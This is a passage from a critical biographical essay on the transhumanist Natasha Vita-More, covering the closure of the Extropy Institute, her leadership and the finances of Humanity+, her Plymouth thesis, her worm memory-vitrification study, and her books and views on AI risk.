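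More revised the text, and a near-final version he circulated in November 2005 includes a new rule that decision-makers should set a point at which they will revisit a decision. This helps with reversible mistakes but not irreversible ones. In the 2020 manifesto, Vita-More describes the principle as placing the burden of proof "on all sides of the debate". Her version is more even-handed and easier to defend, but it doesn't match More's first draft.

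### Why the institute closed

The institute closed in 2006, not 2004. Vita-More told members on 3 May, in the letter *Extropy Institute's Future* (2006), that the board had voted unanimously to close because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The website would become a library of transhumanism, and the remaining effort would go into promoting the Proactionary Principle. The institute published the same letter on its site as *Next Steps*. The letter's list of achievements doesn't include a second Vital Progress Summit, which the institute had scheduled for winter 2005, so the summit probably never took place.

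Lack of money also contributed to the closure. A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, recalled that the institute had "little financial support". The letter attributes the closure to a strategic plan for 2006. Vita-More's master's thesis of the same year was also a strategic plan, so the two may well be connected.

Sympathetic observers disagreed about how much the institute had left to do. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* praised its "hard ground-breaking intellectual work", though the magazine's correspondent had been a keynote speaker at the summit. It also called Vita-More a founder, whereas her letter names only More and Bell. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) regretted the loss of a "unique" libertarian organisation that was "declaring 'victory'". Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* was more critical. It said the institute's chapter had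 effectively ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute would not attempt the kind of expansion the Foresight Institute had managed. That criticism covers much of Vita-More's presidency, and the record of events supports it. The institute held five conferences between 1994 and 2001, but its closure letter lists only the 2004 summit after that.

### From the World Transhumanist Association to Humanity+

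The Extropy Institute and Humanity+ existed side by side for about eight years, although Humanity+'s announcement of Vita-More's departure says that it "followed" the institute. According to Hughes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom organised the WTA in the late 1990s for people who shared the extropians' interest in technology but not necessarily their politics. More and other extropians contributed to its founding declaration, but Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Kathryn Aegis and David Pearce influenced it most. The declaration warned that advanced technology might cause human extinction, called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and endorsed no political party. The association elected a board in late 2001, with Bostrom as chair, and incorporated in Connecticut. By then the Extropy Institute had become an affiliate, after what Hughes calls a "tense initial reception".

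The WTA changed its name to Humanity+ in 2008 but remained the same organisation. *Humanity Plus*, an entry in Cause IQ's database of American non-profits, lists both names under one tax number.

Vita-More's first position at Humanity+ was honorary vice chair, which she held from 2000 to 2005 according to her Rhizome profile. This overlaps with her presidency of the Extropy Institute. According to her CV, she became chair of Humanity+ in 2011 and executive director in 2018. In August 2024 she stepped down and became president emeritus, and the board chose one of its members, Edward Hudgins, to succeed her. Some out-of-date online reference pages still list her as executive director.

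Most judgements of her work in this period concern her speaking. In its announcement, Humanity+ quotes Kurzweil's praise of her as "very engaging, highly regarded", but he was a long-standing ally and the organisation chose the quotation. The New Atlantis, a journal that has often criticised transhumanism, covered her talk at a Humanity+ summit at Harvard in 2010, shortly before she became chair. Its writer heard "grandstanding" in her remarks about the value of all life, and asked why, in that case, transhumanists accepted the destruction of embryos for stem-cell research. The writer later updated the passage. The question is fair to anyone who calls all life precious, but it has little bearing on how she would run an organisation.

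### The claims and the accounts

Humanity+ credits her leadership with over $400,000 in donations for international education. It gives no years, but the figure is plausible. Spread over the thirteen years from 2011 to 2024, it comes to about $31,000 a year, which is below the total revenue of $35,907 that Cause IQ reports for the tax year ending in June 2024. At least some of the money has gone abroad. Humanity+ has helped sponsor the Afrolongevity conference in South Africa and has supported Anyone Can Code and DigiTruck in Ethiopia. Vita-More was also Afrolongevity's director of innovation, according to her CV.

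Humanity+ handled small sums for an international organisation. In its 2024 tax year it spent $48,433, about $12,500 more than it took in, and had assets of $18,545. It reported no employees in 2023. Its finances had been stronger earlier in Vita-More's time as chair. Siviq's *Humanity Plus Inc*, an analysis of the return for July 2016 to June 2017, shows a surplus of 34 per cent of revenue and no debts.

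GiveRadar's *Humanity Plus Inc*, an automated charity rating, reports programme spending of $248,453, or 89 per cent of expenses, against an average of 72 per cent among similar charities. It puts the chief executive's pay at 6.27 per cent of revenue, against an average of 0.48 per cent. The programme figure is about five times the organisation's entire spending in 2024, but GiveRadar gives no year for it, so it can't be used as evidence for or against Vita-More. ProPublica's *Humanity Plus Inc* gathers the returns that the tax authorities have processed since 2012, and adding up the donations in them year by year would test the $400,000 more firmly.

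The other main claim is that 3,000 people attended the 2020 Post-Pandemic Summit, "A Future Free of Disease and Destruction", which she co-produced and co-chaired. No independent count has been found. If most people took part online, the number could mean registrations, live viewers or later views, which can differ greatly.

Hudgins has a background in public policy and founded the Human Achievement Alliance, which brings together entrepreneurs, technologists and "advocates of liberty". When he took over, Humanity+ said he would help develop its strategy, but it announced no new programmes. The 2024 accounts end two months before he started, so they show only the finances he inherited.

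## The doctorate, the memory experiment and the books

### The Plymouth thesis

Vita-More wrote her doctoral thesis, *Life Expansion*, under Roy Ascott, an artist known for his work with computer networks, and Michael Punt. She submitted it to the University of Plymouth's School of Art and Media in April 2012, four years after earning a master of philosophy at the university. Her work there was part of the Planetary Collegium, a doctoral programme for artists and researchers that met in cities around the world. She attended nine of its sessions between 2006 and 2009.

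She asked what conditions would allow artists and designers to set out to lengthen human life. She distinguished life extension, which lengthens the lifespan of a biological animal, from life expansion, which also involves "diversifying the matter in which a person exists", so that someone might eventually live partly or wholly outside a biological body. Her main example was whole brain emulation, which would copy the functions of a brain onto a computer.

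Vita-More found nobody in the arts who was explicitly trying to make people live longer, though performers such as Stelarc had attached devices to the body and bioartists such as Eduardo Kac had altered living organisms. She proposed three media that could fill this gap: "regenerative media" (techniques for renewing the body's cells and tissues), nanorobots and artificial general intelligence. The gap may well be real, but that doesn't mean art can fill it. Artists may not have tried to extend life because that is mostly work for biologists and doctors.

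### Interviews, visits and her own body

To gather evidence, Vita-More interviewed 21 experts on emerging technologies and nine artists and designers, visited four research sites, and carried out eight projects on her own body and identity. She planned five questions for each expert and asked them in person, by telephone, by e-mail or in the virtual world Second Life.

The experts' answers differed. Aubrey de Grey proposed periodically repairing the damage of ageing, without first working out how it arises. Anders Sandberg thought that an emulated brain would need some kind of body, though not an exact copy of a human one. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt argued that people whose memories and thoughts survive in a digital "mindfile" are not really dead. Vita-More called the project "potentially unachievable" and asked Rothblatt whether it relied too heavily on hope.

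She also wanted to learn whether the experts would "support or discourage the notion of life expansion". This was hard to test because she sought interviewees whose work was directly linked to enhancement and longer life, including Ray Kurzweil, Max More and Mike Perry of the cryonics organisation Alcor. Their encouragement is weak evidence of what biologists or neuroscientists in general thought. The interviews are better evidence of what leading proponents were working on around 2011, how they justified it and where they disagreed. Interviews with sceptical researchers on ageing and the brain would have been a stronger test.

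The site visits have a similar weakness. She visited Alcor, de Grey's SENS Foundation and two biotechnology companies, BioTime and Halcyon Molecular. She could observe but not take part in the research, and patents kept some of it secret. She acknowledged that hoping to see progress could lead her to a false positive.

Her own projects covered bone density, muscle, skin, an artificial lens, DNA, brain plasticity, a mindfile and cryonics. The materials included scans, an exercise routine and a commercial genetic test. She had signed up for cryonics in 1991, choosing to have only her brain preserved, so she would need a new body if anyone ever revived her. She writes that she designed Primo Posthuman with this in mind. The projects document what she tried, but they can't show that any of it lengthens life, because she was both the researcher and the only subject.

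Vita-More concluded that her three media were the most suitable for artists and designers, and she offered the thesis as a framework for further research. In the final chapter she admits that her enthusiasm sometimes made her subjective. She also notes that nobody had lived beyond 122 or 123 years, moved into a computer or come back from cryonic suspension, and thinks it "highly improbable" that anyone then alive would become posthuman. These substantial admissions fit poorly with her claim in the same chapter that the ideas she presents are "no longer just theories".

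### Memory in a worm

Interviews could not answer whether a person revived from cryonic preservation would remember anything. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* (2015), an article for the magazine *Cryonics*, Vita-More recalls that she had been thinking about this question for years. Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist whom she had interviewed for the thesis, advised her to work with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Other researchers had already trained the worm and, in separate experiments, preserved and revived it, but nobody had combined the two.

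Vita-More ran the memory experiment with Daniel Barranco, a doctoral student from Spain with expertise in freezing embryos. They published the results in the journal *Rejuvenation Research* in 2015 as *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*.

They trained the worms by olfactory imprinting, in which a very young animal forms a lasting attachment to a smell. They put larvae in a dish with bacteria to eat and wiped benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, on the lid every hour for eight hours. For the untrained larvae, they used distilled water instead.

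A day later they preserved some of the worms by either vitrification or slow freezing. For vitrification, they soaked the worms in protective chemicals for about eleven minutes, sealed them in a narrow device, held them in liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes and rewarmed them quickly in water at 37°C. Almost all of these worms survived. For slow freezing, they put the worms in a glycerol solution and kept them at −80°C for two weeks. Only about 20 per cent of these worms survived.

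The researchers tested the worms' memory in adulthood, five days after training, not counting the time in storage. They placed 20 worms at a time on the centre line of a square plate, with benzaldehyde at one end and water at the other, and recorded their positions every 15 minutes for an hour. They averaged the positions on a scale from −6 at the water end to +6 at the benzaldehyde end.

They compared trained and untrained worms in five conditions: no treatment, the vitrification chemicals alone, full vitrification, the freezing chemicals alone, and full slow freezing. The chemicals-only groups were a good precaution because they could show whether the chemicals, rather than the cold, had changed the worms' behaviour. Each of the ten groups had at least 100 worms, and the published statistics imply 70 plates in all.

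Untrained worms already like benzaldehyde a little, so the experiment tested whether trained worms would go further towards it. Trained worms did go further, generally scoring about twice as high as untrained ones, whether or not they had been preserved. Unpreserved trained worms averaged 4.23, the highest score, and unpreserved untrained worms averaged 1.34, the lowest. Trained worms that had been vitrified scored 0.72 points below trained worms that had not been vitrified, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305).

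This is good evidence that the vitrified worms kept much of what they had learned, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that preservation had not modified the mechanism of memory at all. A difference of 0.72 is about a quarter of the gap between the highest and lowest groups, so the experiment could have missed a partial loss of memory.

The result for slow freezing is less clear. According to one sentence in the paper, trained and untrained worms did not differ after slow freezing, which would mean the memory was lost. The rest of the paper contradicts this, so the sentence is probably a mistake and may have been meant to compare two trained groups. The result also applies only to the minority of worms that survived slow freezing.

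Alcor paid for the study and gave Vita-More space for a laboratory. She had been an Alcor member for about 25 years, and her husband, More, was its president and chief executive. The paper names Alcor as the funder and thanks More, but declares no conflicting financial interests. Alcor had an obvious interest in a positive result. That doesn't show the result is wrong, but a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be valuable. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (Radomski and Vita-More, 2026) reports that there had been none by October 2026.

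### From worms to people

The experiment answers a basic objection to cryonics, that stopping an animal's biological activity must erase what it has learned. At least one kind of memory in one simple animal can survive the process. But preserving a person is different in almost every respect that matters:

| | The vitrified worms | Human cryonics |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | About 86 billion |
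| Condition at the start | Alive and healthy | Legally dead, usually after some loss of oxygen |
| Protective chemicals | Soak into a tiny body in minutes | Must reach the whole brain through its blood vessels |
| Cooling and warming | Very fast and fairly even | Slower and uneven, with a risk of fractures |
| Revival | Nearly all | None so far |

The type of memory matters too, because imprinting in this worm depends on a single pair of neurons, whereas a person's memories involve vast networks. The authors could not tell whether the worms' memory lay in the structure of connections between neurons or in a more fragile chemical state. The distinction is important for cryonics, which has to preserve whatever holds a memory.

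In the journal, Vita-More and Barranco called the result "a preliminary step", but in *Cryonics* Vita-More adapted Neil Armstrong's words on the Moon, calling it a small step for a nematode and a giant leap for cryonics. She hoped to go on to animals with more complex nervous systems, such as the Alaskan wood frog, which freezes in winter and thaws in spring.

Later research has added context to the result but has not confirmed it. Harvey, Mandawala and colleagues (2019) released data for a study whose title reports "limited long-term effects" of cryopreservation on the same species. This is encouraging about the worms' general condition but does not address memory. Tran's *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory* reports that the worms normally remember smells for only two or three hours but forget them more slowly when chilled. A repeat of the 2015 experiment could therefore usefully include a group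 of worms that are chilled but not preserved.

*Structural brain preservation* (2024) cites research on the worm as evidence that long-term memory does not need continuous brain activity. It also cites preserved slices of rabbit brain and surgery in which doctors cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, without major effects on long-term memory. The surgical evidence comes from humans, but those patients' brains are never vitrified.

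Vita-More had become more cautious by 2026. She and Carrie Radomski write that the worm study demonstrates a possibility in a simple system and is not direct evidence about mammalian brains. They also discuss a recent report of vitrified animal and human brains that kept their fine structure despite shrinkage and some damage. If memories depend on that structure, preserving it is necessary, but nobody has revived such a brain to test whether its memories survived.

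Their paper is mainly about what should happen if a member of a cryonics organisation dies while pregnant, a subject that cryonics had neglected. They searched for studies of preserving a pregnant person or a fetus in the womb and found none. They predict that protective chemicals would cross the placenta slowly, leaving the fetus with a lower concentration than the mother, and that the difference would vary with the stage of pregnancy. Such a case could plausibly arise, since 171 of the 1,411 members at the two organisations that gave figures for age and sex were women aged 20 to 50. Radomski and Vita-More propose research and policies for these organisations but do not claim that preservation would work.

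### The books and their critics

Vita-More's books are mainly about culture and ideas. *Create/Recreate* (1999) collects her essays on the culture she expected the new millennium to bring, and *Transhumanism: What Is It?* is an introduction for general readers. The most substantial is her anthology with More, *The Transhumanist Reader*, which has 42 contributors. It collects older and newer arguments for transhumanism, including Sandberg's essay on morphological freedom (the claimed right to alter one's own body) and More's Proactionary Principle. Her own chapters add art and design and present the idea of life expansion.

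Her clearest short defence of transhumanism is *Contested Culture* (2013), an article that reuses parts of the thesis. She argues that radical life extension is plausible and would not go against human nature. Humans have always changed themselves with tools, she says, so changing ourselves is "species-typical", or normal for our species. She also argues that medicine's idea of "normal" ignores how much people differ and what they want. Small enhancements could gradually change what counts as normal.

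These arguments are in tension. If what is normal should not limit what people do, then the normality of self-alteration does little to justify it. War is also typical of our species, but that doesn't justify war. Her better argument is that people should be free to choose. She wants a civil right to modify one's own biology and protection for anyone who refuses, which does not depend on any theory of human nature.

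She is less convincing on whether radical life extension will arrive. She borrows the biophysicist Gregory Stock's advice to concentrate on "the zone where desire and feasibility intersect", but most of her evidence concerns desire. Smartphones and cheap genetic tests show that people will adopt new technology, but not that anyone can slow ageing enough to raise the maximum human lifespan.

Alexander Thomas (2022) makes a different criticism in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*. He argues that transhumanists treat technology as a tool they can use for any purpose, and neglect the economic and political system that produces it. He quotes More and Vita-More's call in the *Reader* for "inclusivity, plurality, and continuous questioning of our knowledge", and argues that development under advanced capitalism is incompatible with all three. He thinks living up to these principles may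 require radical social reform.

Vita-More does not answer Thomas directly in these works, which all predate his thesis. In 2013 she told critics in general that the debate needed better understanding instead of "unproductive bias and misinterpretation". She mentioned the cost of new technology only briefly, remarking that "passions can outweigh costs". Her doctoral thesis contains a fuller reply, in which the policy writer Sonia Arrison tells her that one man paid $350,000 to have his genome sequenced and that prices would fall. Prices did fall, and cheaper technology does reach more people.

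But falling prices answer only part of Thomas's criticism. He is also concerned with what companies choose to develop and whose interests it serves. A legal right to refuse enhancement, for example, could stop the state from forcing people to enhance themselves, but it would not help much if employers came to prefer enhanced workers. Still, Thomas goes too far when he says that transhumanism can stand for nothing beyond a naive devotion to "progress". Vita-More is also committed to people's right to refuse enhancement, although she says little about the economic conditions that would let them exercise it.

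### Artificial intelligence and risk

AI is a secondary subject in most of this work, and Vita-More usually treats it as a means of improving or extending human life. In a column for the website Nanotechnology Now on 24 January 2008, she discussed a dispute among transhumanists over whether AGI or molecular manufacturing would come first and which would do more to cure human suffering. In another column that April, she argued that anyone promoting new technologies must be ready to accept criticism, because it can expose problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

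In her 2012 thesis, Vita-More presented AGI as one of three media for artists. It might strengthen a person's thinking, animate an avatar or help a copied mind to function. Her closest example was Bina48, a robot head that the roboticist David Hanson and his team built as a likeness of Bina Rothblatt. She said the value of AGI was still more theoretical than practical. She also asked which version would be in control if one person existed at once as a body, a robot, an avatar and an upload. The neuroscientist Randal Koene added that the copies would have different experiences and would somehow need to be synchronised, but neither he nor Vita-More had a solution.

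Vita-More discusses danger only briefly in the thesis. She lists pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and runaway nanotechnology, and places battles between superintelligent computers and humans among "science fiction threatening scenarios". She wanted to separate reasonable caution from fears drawn from fiction. But she also thought that superintelligence would "most likely develop" and that questions about AGI needed immediate attention. If so, its dangers deserved a fuller discussion than a brief mention as science fiction.

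In both the thesis and *Contested Culture*, she proposes the term "evolvability risk" for anything that might prevent humans from becoming transhuman and then posthuman. Her two main examples are extinction and tyranny. The term is biased, since it implies that failing to become posthuman is a loss but doesn't cover the possibility that the change itself might go badly.

Vita-More's approach to governance in 2012 and 2013 starts from individual rights. She objects to the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's call for the state to regulate biotechnology, and proposes starting from morphological freedom instead. That principle works best for decisions that mainly affect the person making them, such as whether to accept a prosthetic. It offers much less guidance on a powerful AI system, which could affect people who never agreed to its use.
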